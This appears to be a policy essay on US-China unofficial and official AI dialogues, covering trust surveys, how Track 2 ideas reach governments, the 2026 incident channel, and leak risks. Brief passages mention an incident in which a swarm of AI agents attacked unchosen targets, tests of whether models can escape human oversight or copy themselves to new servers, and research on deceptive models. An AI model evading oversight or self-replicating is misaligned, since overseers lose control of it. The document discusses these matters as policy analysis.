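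Academic and research organisations scored highest, averaging 3.67, followed by civil society groups, national governments and regional institutions. Companies scored lowest, at 2.54. Each score is an average across five qualities, so it measures general standing more than trust alone. In the interviews, people said they distrusted companies because of the profit motive, secrecy about models and the concentration of power in a few firms.

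A survey of 17 people cannot support fine distinctions, and company staff were underrepresented. The students found that most groups rated their own kind about 0.4 points higher than others did. Company respondents showed no statistically significant bias, but there were so few of them that the test was unlikely to detect one. The study also concentrated on Latin America, with Africa as a comparison, so it provides little evidence about how American and Chinese officials view each other's companies. Still, the gap of more than a full point between researchers and companies is large enough to take seriously, and it matches the reactions to Amodei's essay.

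The respondents did not want to exclude companies. When asked what would improve trust, they most often chose public transparency requirements, followed by shared technical standards and an independent oversight body. They considered training, incident reporting and shared definitions of risk the most feasible areas for cooperation, and sharing details of advanced models or access to computing power the least feasible. This suggests that participants in a dialogue should ask a company what went wrong in an incident before they ask how the model works.

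### Engineers, Chinese firms and observers

Some of the people Ebner and her colleagues interviewed complained that companies send policy or diplomatic staff to informal talks rather than the engineers who build the models. The students recommended inviting more engineers, though they could not say how to persuade companies to send them.

Companies would be better witnesses if they sent engineers. An engineer who investigated an incident can answer follow-up questions that a policy director would have to refer to colleagues. Engineers may also be less practised at using every answer to argue for a particular law. But they often own shares in their employers, have secrets to keep, and may reveal more than they intend. An organiser who wants to know how a safeguard failed should ask for an engineer, but engineers cannot commit the company, so a promise to delay a release has to come from someone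 with the authority to make it.

Inviting companies from both countries would address another weakness, the limited role of Chinese companies in earlier efforts. The Geneva meetings of 2023 included American developers but no large Chinese ones, and three American executives led the appeal of 2026. Companies from both countries have worked together on narrower subjects. Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in drawing up security standards for language models through a Geneva-based body, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*.

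The companies' competing interests could make their agreement more credible. Many Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to models kept on their own servers. A rule on releases would affect the two groups very differently. If Alibaba and Anthropic both said that a certain test was workable, officials could give that more weight than either company's word alone. Agreement is less reassuring when all the companies would gain, for example from rules that keep out newcomers. Competition law also limits what they may agree among themselves, and Chinese companies may be reluctant to contradict their government in front of foreigners.

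A third option is to make companies observers, who may attend and answer questions but do not negotiate or help to draft the text. This suits the role of witness and makes it harder for a company to shape a rule while officials are writing it. But observers hear what governments are planning, which is commercially valuable. Organisers could limit this problem by inviting companies only to the sessions where officials need their evidence. Companies can also still lobby officials outside the sessions, and governments that want a promise from a company would have to ask for it separately, preferably in public and with a deadline, as in Seoul.

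Evaluators embedded in AI companies might eventually give governments another source of evidence, since they would see unreleased models and incidents but would not profit from sales. Officials would still have to ask who chose them, who paid them and what the company allowed them to repeat. METR, which Amodei suggested for the job, is American, so Beijing might not trust it much more than it trusts Anthropic. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese evaluator inside Zhipu, unless American experts could question that evaluator and check some of the answers.

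## How unofficial talks reach governments

Researchers and companies can improve a discussion, but it changes relations between states only if someone in government hears about it and acts. Scholars of Track 2 use the term "transfer" for the movement of ideas, information or relationships from unofficial talks into government decisions. Transfer is the third premise of the case for hybrid dialogue, and the case fails without it. It does not guarantee the fourth premise, that governments then judge or treat each other differently, because a government can adopt a good idea from an unofficial meeting and trust its rival no more than before.

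### Routes into government

The simplest route is a briefing, such as the meetings with Pentagon officials that the American team arranged around its Track 2 talks on military AI in Thailand in May 2024. One member, a former senior official, told DefenseScoop that former officials "can just go talk to our old colleagues and basically debrief over a beer", and hoped that the Chinese participants did the same. If they didn't, only the US government learned about the other side's thinking from these meetings.

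Participants may also take office later. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran unofficial workshops for Israelis and Palestinians for about two decades before the Oslo accord of 1993, and several participants later became official negotiators or advised negotiators. They already knew some of their counterparts. This route is slow, and it is easy to assume without evidence. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation at Geneva in 2024, had once been a fellow at Brookings, but that does not show he took part in its dialogue with Chinese experts or used anything from it.

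Officials who attend unofficial talks don't need to be briefed on them afterward. The Chinese official who proposed a "75% safety level" for weapons saw for himself how the Americans reacted. But everyone else may speak more carefully when officials are in the room.

Sometimes a government starts the process. It gives outsiders an idea to try on the other side, then negotiates officially if the response is good. Because the idea came from the government, such cases show that Track 2 talks are useful to governments, but not that they influence them.

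### Research on transfer

Judging his own work, Kelman argued in 1995 that his workshops had helped the Oslo process by preparing people to negotiate, supplying ideas, and making the political atmosphere more favourable. The political scientist Esra Çuhadar attempted a more systematic study in *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009), tracing what passed from unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem into official negotiations and policy. She distinguished effects on the process, such as how negotiators prepared and framed a problem, from effects on the outcome, meaning the terms they agreed.

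The distinction matters because the two governments never reached a final settlement on either subject. Unofficial work can change how negotiators talk about Jerusalem without leading to an agreement, so an organiser who reports that "officials used our paper" is claiming only to have influenced the process.

Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND study of security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, describes three stages by which unofficial talks reach governments. Participants first change their own thinking, then adapt the new ideas to politics at home, and finally pass them to officials. Kaye found more evidence of changed thinking than of changed policy.

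The Canadian scholar Peter Jones has organised unofficial dialogues and works mainly from cases and practitioners' experience. He treats transfer, the movement of ideas from the talks to governments, as something to plan from the start, when organisers choose whom to invite. That choice involves a trade-off, because people close to a government can get its attention but tend to defend its positions, while independent people think more freely but may struggle to get officials to listen.

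Most of this research concerns conflicts in which official contact was scarce or politically risky. The United States and China have embassies, summits and a standing trade negotiation, so they have less need for unofficial talks. The evidence also overrepresents successful dialogues, because people who think their dialogue mattered are happy to be interviewed about it, and dialogues that achieved nothing leave few records.

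### Two long-running dialogues

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have discussed AI in national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams met regularly in neutral countries and held their ninth meeting in Munich in February 2024, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They kept the talks quiet partly to help their governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

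Shortly before the first official talks, Brookings published some of the points the teams had agreed on. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, including the rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and on proportionate force, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

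The teams also began a glossary, starting with six terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They set side by side the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than trying to write a shared one. This format is well suited to passing on to governments, because an official can use the comparison without conceding anything.

The Thailand meeting belonged to another series, in which Jack Shanahan, the retired general, takes part. Besides definitions and weapons testing, that group worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons and on how to investigate accidents. Neither military would let the other's investigators in, so the group looked for standards that would give each side some reason to believe the other had found the cause of an accident and would keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. A proposal this specific would be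 easy to recognise in an official document, but the lists of results that the two governments published in September 2026 contain nothing like it.

The former senior official also told DefenseScoop that without Track 2, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the November 2023 summit between Biden and Xi, because officials first had to become comfortable enough with the subject to recommend it to their leaders. That may be true of some officials, but AI would very likely have reached the leaders' agenda anyway. ChatGPT had been out for a year by then, and both governments had signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risks two weeks earlier.

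### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation is the best-known result credited to unofficial talks on AI.

Shanahan told NPR that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track 2 level. The newsletter aisafetychina instead credits the official dialogue, writing in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the May 2024 talks produced the agreement later that year.

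| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua begin their dialogue |
| August 2022 | The United States, Britain and France publicly commit to human control of nuclear decisions |
| November 2023 | The *South China Morning Post* reports that Biden and Xi may pledge to keep AI out of nuclear control; they agree only to hold talks on AI |
| Early 2024 | Brookings discloses that the two teams agree on human control |
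| 2 May 2024 | A US State Department official publicly urges China and Russia to match the 2022 commitment |
| 14 May 2024 | First official talks on AI, in Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control |

The order of events is consistent with Shanahan's claim. Unofficial experts from both countries had agreed on the principle at least six months before their presidents did, and Brookings had said so publicly.

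The United States had held this position since 2022 and was asking China to adopt it, so American support for the statement did not depend on Track 2 talks. It is less clear why China agreed. Chinese experts may have told officials in Beijing that the commitment was harmless and that the Americans were serious about it. Or American officials, who had evidently been discussing the idea with their Chinese counterparts for a year, may have kept asking until the departing president's last meeting with Xi, when the two governments needed something to announce. Either explanation, or a mixture of the two, fits the timeline.

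The newsletter's account also has little public evidence behind it beyond the order of events. The statement came after the Geneva talks, but those talks went badly, and each side left complaining about the other.

The phrase "only possible" is therefore too strong. Years of discussion plausibly made the statement easier to agree on, for example by showing American officials that Chinese experts could accept the principle and by giving both sides wording they had already tried out. Officials on both sides very likely learned something from these meetings.

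The statement is also weak evidence of trust. Few leaders want a machine to decide on nuclear war, and a government that planned to deceive its rival could have made the same promise without giving anything up. The statement still allows AI to detect an attack and recommend a response, as long as a human makes the final decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, whose views aisafetychina summarises, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on more detailed red lines and to bring in the other nuclear powers.

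### Restoring military talks after 2022

Sarah Beran's account of how the US and Chinese militaries resumed contact is better evidence. China cut off direct military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beran, who was handling China at the White House, told NPR that American officials then used Track 2 dialogues to test ideas about how senior the resumed talks should be and what they should cover, before negotiating through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks in November 2023.

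She received the answers herself, so she knows what the government did with them, whereas Shanahan infers it from outside. She also describes a specific mechanism with identifiable content. Her account still comes from one American, and she is about to head the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues. Confirmation from a Chinese official who remembered hearing the same ideas would strengthen it a great deal.

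Track 2 was probably not the main reason the talks resumed. Beijing had refused a meeting between its defence minister, Li Shangfu, and his US counterpart, citing American sanctions on Li. China removed him from office three weeks before the summit. Both presidents also wanted the summit to succeed. Beran describes a government using unofficial talks to work out the details of something it already wanted. This kind of transfer is modest, but it is the easiest to believe, because officials were already looking for an answer.

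### Pugwash and missile defence

The best-documented case in which outsiders may have changed a government's mind comes from the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They were named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one in 1957. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued for limiting defences against nuclear missiles. They reasoned that if one state could shoot down some of its rival's missiles, the rival would build more, and both would be less secure.

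Soviet participants mostly rejected the case against missile defence, because they thought it absurd to object to a weapon that only protected people. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, said much the same to President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in June 1967. Yet a year later Moscow agreed to discuss limits on missile defence, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

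Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses interviews and documents that became available after the Cold War to trace how the argument spread. Soviet scientists heard it at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, and some of them had access to the leadership. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) similarly traces how the idea of arms control spread from American strategists to Soviet ones.

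Other factors also pushed Moscow toward limits on missile defence. McNamara was making the same argument officially. In September 1967 the United States announced its own missile defence system, which gave Soviet leaders a good reason to want limits on both countries' systems. The Soviet system was expensive and performed poorly. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked in the Soviet weapons programme and not in Pugwash, urged the leadership in July 1967 to accept a moratorium, so at least some Soviet scientists could reach that conclusion without meeting any Americans.

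Even so, the evidence for influence is stronger for the missile defence talks than for the nuclear statement of 2024. The American scientists argued that missile defence was a bad investment for both sides. The Soviet side found this idea strange and at first opposed it, but Soviet policy later moved towards it, and historians can name some of the people who passed it on. The Soviet Union didn't have to trust the United States to accept the argument, which changed what Moscow wanted more than what it thought of Washington.

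Evangelista also noticed that outsiders find it hard to get an idea to the top of a centralised state, but an idea that gets there can quickly become policy. In Washington, it is easy to be heard but hard to make a policy last. If this is also true of China, a Track 2 dialogue might go for years without visible effect on Beijing and then have a large one. In its early years, it would look the same as a dialogue that will never have any effect. Ryan Hass, who runs the Brookings dialogue together with David Edelman, describes a similar pattern, according to Brookings, in which some meetings seem to achieve nothing and then there is sudden progress.

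### The official talks of 2026

The two governments returned to official talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no agenda. aisafetychina quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the talks were meant to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. He predicted they would start within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July. On 21 July Reuters was still reporting the talks as a plan, according to Asia Times (2026).

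Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. Bessent told reporters the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese state news agency's report on the talks had only one sentence on AI, which did not mention the proposal.

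Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the proposal became an agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the new AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh of eight. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The White House published matching commitments on AI and announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

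Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent spoke on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, the Track 2 organiser that Beran will lead. He said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say when the incident channel would start or how alerts would work, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted.

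Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi saying the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, so it is unclear whether the governments counted this meeting as the "next exchange" they had promised for November. Trump used the occasion to oppose global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

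A day later, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's written account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Bessent's wording also varied, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) shows. He first applied the agreement to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

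These rules would have very different effects. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the others. The rule about major operations would forbid almost nothing that either military does now, since neither is likely to let software start an invasion. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the summit that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

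| Meeting | In writing | Reported by one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China: the two governments will set up an AI dialogue | Bessent: it will aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| New York, September | China: the two sides discussed AI | Bessent: the United States proposed incident notification |
| Washington, September | Both: a dialogue, a next exchange in November, and an incident channel | White House: the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |
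| Shenzhen, November | China: Xi called for coordination on safety and for human control of AI | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions |

### Trust, alarm or bargaining?

A state shows trust when it holds back at some risk to itself. Neither government has given anything up, so this record is weak evidence of growing trust. Talking about risks requires little of either government, and so does a channel that nobody has to use. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In his speech the week before, Bessent had said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

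Shared alarm explains more about why the talks resumed in May, a month after Anthropic's Mythos model had worried both governments. Bessent's stated aim was to keep such models away from third parties, which both countries want whatever they think of each other. According to aisafetychina, on the day Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, published an essay that cited Mythos and warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

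Bargaining probably explains some of it too. The officials who handle tariffs also negotiated on AI in New York, and leaders at a summit need results they can both announce. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators saw the American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead. Looser chip controls would have been the obvious concession for Beijing to seek in exchange for the incident channel, but the controls were tightened. Beijing may have accepted the channel simply because it was useful and required little of China.

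Alarm seems to best explain why the governments started talking again, and the calendar of summits may explain when they announced each step. Private talks might have helped by showing each side that the other's alarm was real. Edelman thought it important to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast even for China's government. Scott Kennedy, whose think tank also runs Track 2 talks, told NPR that the talks give policy circles "a sort of road map" of how the other side might react. Being better able to predict those reactions could be valuable in a crisis.

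The incident channel could eventually provide evidence of trust. If an American company lost control of a swarm of AI agents and Washington told Beijing before journalists found out, Washington would be giving its rival embarrassing and possibly exploitable information in the belief that Beijing would not misuse it. A few such warnings in both directions would be stronger evidence of trust than summit statements.

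### Telling influence from coincidence

The incident channel also shows how hard it is to prove that ideas from unofficial talks reached governments. According to aisafetychina, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS and Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings dialogue, published a list of narrow areas for cooperation on 12 May 2026. The list included communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents and technical exchanges on safety evaluation. By November the two governments had agreed to a channel for incidents and, according to Bessent, expected to exchange testing practices. A supporter of Track 2 could easily cite this as a success.

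But many people had proposed the same things. OpenAI and Berkeley's 2023 workshop listed crisis hotlines and incident-sharing, and hotlines between rival powers date from the 1960s. Bessent presented the notification mechanism as an American idea, and an official could have thought of it without ever hearing of the Brookings dialogue. If unofficial talks had an effect here, it may have been to make Beijing more willing to accept the proposal, which would leave little public evidence.

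Bayes' rule shows why finding an agreement's idea in an earlier dialogue is only weak evidence that the dialogue influenced the agreement. Suppose you first think there is a 50 percent chance of influence. Participants would have discussed the idea beforehand in 90 percent of cases with influence and perhaps 60 percent of cases without it, because experts discuss whatever governments are worried about. Learning that they discussed it therefore raises your estimate only to 60 percent. Now suppose the agreement also contains an unusual detail from the dialogue, such as the Thailand group's idea of keeping a weapon out of service until investigators have found the fault. If you would expect such a detail in 30 percent of cases with influence but 3 percent of cases without it, your estimate rises to about 94 percent. These numbers are made up, but unusual ideas are stronger evidence of influence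 than common ones.

Testimony from the officials who received the ideas would also help, particularly if they come from both countries and have no connection with Track 2. So would evidence that a government opposed an idea before its experts met the other side and accepted it afterwards, as the Soviet Union did with missile defence. Internal memos would be better still, but historians had to wait about thirty years for Soviet memos and may wait longer for China's.

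Evaluations of these dialogues should also count the proposals that governments didn't adopt. A dialogue that has produced forty proposals over seven years will probably match a few official agreements by luck, and without a record, people will remember the nuclear statement and forget the other proposals. If organisers kept a dated, confidential list of everything participants proposed, researchers could later work out what share governments adopted and compare it with the share for similar ideas that never went through a dialogue.

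## Leaks, intelligence gathering and political backlash

An unofficial dialogue can do damage even if it influences neither government, because it puts people who know valuable secrets in a room with their rivals. The case for hybrid dialogue therefore depends on its fifth premise, that organisers can keep the harms smaller than the gains. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that generally favours such talks, has published two guides to their risks.

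### How a meeting can leak

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish proliferation from unintended capability disclosure. Proliferation is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. Unintended capability disclosure happens when information about a country's AI capabilities gets out against its government's wishes. An engineer who explains how to train a model to find software flaws contributes to proliferation. If she only mentions that her company's unreleased model already finds them, she has disclosed a capability, even though her listeners couldn't build the model themselves.

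Safety research can lead to proliferation because some techniques make a model more useful as well as safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The model becomes less likely to do something harmful by mistake, but it also gets better at following instructions, which an army would value.

People can reveal a capability without stating a secret. If American delegates spend a whole day on AI-designed viruses, their Chinese counterparts may infer, rightly or wrongly, that American companies have seen something alarming in their latest models. A rival that learns of a weakness can attack it, and may also take bolder risks once it knows what the other side lacks.

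It is less clear whether disclosure speeds up the race. Better information would reassure a government that was racing because it overestimated its rival, but it would alarm one that had underestimated its rival. Guest and Williams cite two formal models with different results. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

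Guest and colleagues argue against overstating the risk that dialogues will spread know-how. A researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it, and one who thinks sharing is wrong will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. American and Chinese researchers also already work together so much that a few days of talks add little. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017.

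This argument applies better to professors than to company staff, who know things their employers have chosen not to publish. Both IAPS guides also base their reasoning on how a leak could happen rather than on actual cases. Leaks at AI dialogues therefore remain a feared harm, though outsiders would find it hard to detect a leak at a closed meeting.

### Safer and riskier topics

Guest and Williams sort possible topics by how likely discussion of them is to cause leaks. Their main criterion is whether people can discuss a topic usefully without unpublished information about technical details or system capabilities.

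| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk | Reason for the higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Whether outsiders should audit models before release | Exactly how a company audits its own model for misuse | Details may expose the model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Which dangers regulators should tackle first | The answer may reflect tests of unreleased models |
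| International rules | What would count as crossing a red line | Private test results showing which danger will come first | They show how advanced a country's systems are |
| Keeping AI from third parties | When researchers should withhold a paper | How a company protects its model weights | A thief could use the details |
| How accidents happen | Published research on models that deceive | A fault in an unreleased model | It may reveal what the model can do |
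| Safety techniques | Detecting when a system behaves abnormally | Improving human feedback in training | It makes the model more useful too |
| Testing | Whether a model can escape human oversight | Whether it can help build biological weapons | Testers try to bring out the ability, so their methods could teach a rival to do the same |

The topics in the table's safer column leave plenty to talk about, but they offer less information that participants couldn't get by reading. Guest and Williams acknowledge this trade-off. For example, a discussion of red lines would be more productive if a company could say which ones its unreleased model was approaching, but a government might want to keep that secret. Companies are invited mainly because they have such information, so an organiser who follows the table strictly gives up much of the benefit of including them.

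The last row is also out of date. In 2024 Guest and Williams found it harder to imagine a rival weaponising a model's ability to evade oversight than its knowledge of biology. Weaponising evasion has become easier to imagine since the incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had chosen. A government might want to build software that spreads in the same way, and tests of how well a model copies itself to new servers would help it do so.

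Bucknall and colleagues looked at joint research instead of conversation, and added the risk that a partner does deliberate harm. They judged two areas easier for rivals than the rest: verification, which means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a training run used, and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. These are easier because verification research mostly checks existing claims and protocols record what both sides know. Shared computing infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder, because people can use the computers for other purposes and joint testing may give a rival access to the models.

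Even cooperation on verification carries risks. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre may also see how its security works, and a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. Still, verification may be the best subject for rivals to work on together, because states need it most when they don't trust each other, and each is more likely to accept a tool that its own engineers helped to build.

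Bucknall and colleagues describe a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Many AI safeguards depend more closely on the system they protect, so they may be harder to share in this way.

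### Rivalry and reputations

Talks about the dangers of AI could make people keener to build it. Arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe means arguing that it will be very powerful, and some listeners will mainly conclude that their own country should get it first. Guest and colleagues say that they and people they know have repeatedly seen others react this way, at least for a time. This evidence is anecdotal and does not come from dialogues between states, but the reaction is plausible.

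They suggest spending little time on military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose. This advice is better suited to scientists discussing accidents than to former generals, and it would rule out the Brookings dialogue and Jack Shanahan's series on military AI, the two that most plausibly influenced governments.

Participants can also lose influence at home. Several people associated with the Pugwash conferences suffered for their involvement, and at times the conferences seemed tainted. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a hostile analysis of the conferences. Such damage affects more than the individuals, because a scientist whom officials regard as naive or disloyal can no longer bring them ideas.

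American politics in 2026 gives participants some reason to worry. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, writes that President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. His government agreed to a dialogue with Beijing in the same month. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, also noted the contrast between the two governments' discussions and Trump's public statements. In these conditions, officials may privately encourage an American who joins an unofficial dialogue but not defend that person if a congressional committee objects.

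### The hawkish case

Hawks in Washington think that AI talks with China favour Beijing. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who wrote about the talks for ChinaTalk, disagrees but lays out several of the hawks' objections. With a few additions, these objections make a serious case against the talks.

American companies make the most capable models, so China would learn more than the United States even if both sides were equally candid. Chinese delegates may be less candid, because they tend to have closer ties to their government and more to fear from speaking freely. The Chinese government also has more power than the American government to direct how companies use anything its delegates report back.

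Talks take time, and delay suits whichever side prefers things as they are. Kimmel writes that delay is "almost certainly China's objective" in some domains. If Washington were considering a new limit on chip exports a month before a summit, officials who wanted the summit to go well would have a reason to wait, and Chinese companies could stock up in the meantime. Guest and Williams mention a related complaint from US policymakers that America has to make concessions just to get China to talk.

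China might also use dialogue to divide American opinion. The Chinese Communist Party has long practised "united front" work, winning over influential people outside the party. A party department co-hosted the August 2026 dialogue in Beijing, and the American delegates met Wang Huning, who chairs the party's main forum for this work. A hawk would expect prominent Americans to come home from such meetings and argue for restraint, while nobody in China could do so as freely.

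States may also break their promises. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such theft. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The security firm FireEye recorded a steep fall in Chinese break-ins, but the fall began about a year before the agreement. By late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was publicly accusing China of violating the agreement. A promise about AI could be even harder to check, because a hacker leaves traces on the victim's network, while a secret training run may leave none abroad.

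If all this is right, talks are harmful, because the United States would slow down while China would not, and Americans would wrongly believe that somebody was dealing with the problem.

The evidence for these charges is uneven, and delay is the best documented. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with Beijing, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. But that concession came from official bargaining over tariffs and minerals, not from a dialogue on AI safety. A year later, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, so talking about AI does not always delay restrictions on China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, sensibly concludes that governments should keep AI risks out of the wider economic contest. That was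 hard in September, when the officials negotiating on trade also handled AI.

The charge about dividing opinion is more speculative. Many Americans feared advanced AI before they had any contact with Chinese hosts, and fear of AI does not necessarily make people lenient towards Beijing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for example, wants both slower AI development and tighter chip controls.

The record of broken promises is a strong argument against relying on promises that nobody can check, but a weaker one against talking, because two governments can compare warnings about terrorists without believing each other's pledges. Kimmel's answer is similar. He would leave export controls to the economic negotiators, accept that the two countries will never agree on censorship, and work on the dangers that remain.

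He also asked two groups of experts to rate twelve topics for official talks by how valuable cooperation would be and how likely progress was. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group, six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

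Hawks could reasonably say that the people who have negotiated with Beijing expect the least from it, though both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. Kimmel found the participants largely through his own contacts, so the poll doesn't show how common either view is.

China has hawks too. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Although American and Chinese hawks can't both be right that the other side gains more overall, they can both be right that the other side hopes to learn something it could use.

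### Talks as a source of intelligence

Some former American officials reverse the first hawkish objection, arguing that the United States should talk because of what it can learn. Jeannette Chu, the former export-control attaché who spoke of exploiting China's vulnerabilities, told an Asia Society audience in San Francisco that dialogue was "self-preservation from a national security standpoint", according to Chow.

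This is a good reason for a suspicious government to permit talks, and it doesn't depend on China keeping any promise. The drawback is that the other side may say less. For example, a Chinese engineer may have to decide whether to admit that his company's safeguards fail against a certain attack. To use invented numbers, he gains 6 if the Americans use the admission to help design a joint safeguard and loses 10 if they exploit it. If the probability of exploitation is q, his expected gain is 6(1 − q) − 10q, or 6 − 16q, so he should speak only if q is below 3/8. Every American who publicly praises talks as a source of intelligence raises the engineer's estimate of q.

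The intelligence motive also makes attendance a poor signal of a state's intentions. A state that plans to exploit its rival wants to learn about that rival at least as much as a state that seeks mutual restraint does, so both will accept the invitation.

Thorbecke thinks the aim should be visibility rather than trust. She wants each side to see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about those fears, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. The same information can also be used to find vulnerabilities. If a Chinese official says he worries about unreliable AI in the power grid, the Americans have a reason to believe he takes safety seriously, but they also learn of a weakness they could target.

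The Open Skies Treaty handled this by letting its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, using certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. Every member knew that the flights gathered intelligence, and roughly how much. AI negotiators could do the same by agreeing beforehand what each side will disclose and making the disclosures reciprocal. A state that discloses something useful on those terms takes a small risk for the sake of cooperation, which is better evidence of goodwill than merely attending the talks. But this approach suits official exchanges better than open-ended conversation, where the most interesting remarks are unplanned. It also does not end suspicion permanently. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, each accusing the other of breaking it.

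### What the law allows

American participants first have to consider export controls. Under US rules, sharing controlled technical information with a foreigner can count as an export, even if the conversation takes place in California. Published information and most basic university research are exempt. A professor can discuss her published papers with a Chinese colleague, but an engineer who describes an unpublished method for making advanced chips may need a licence. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may also ask researchers to check their partners against sanctions lists.

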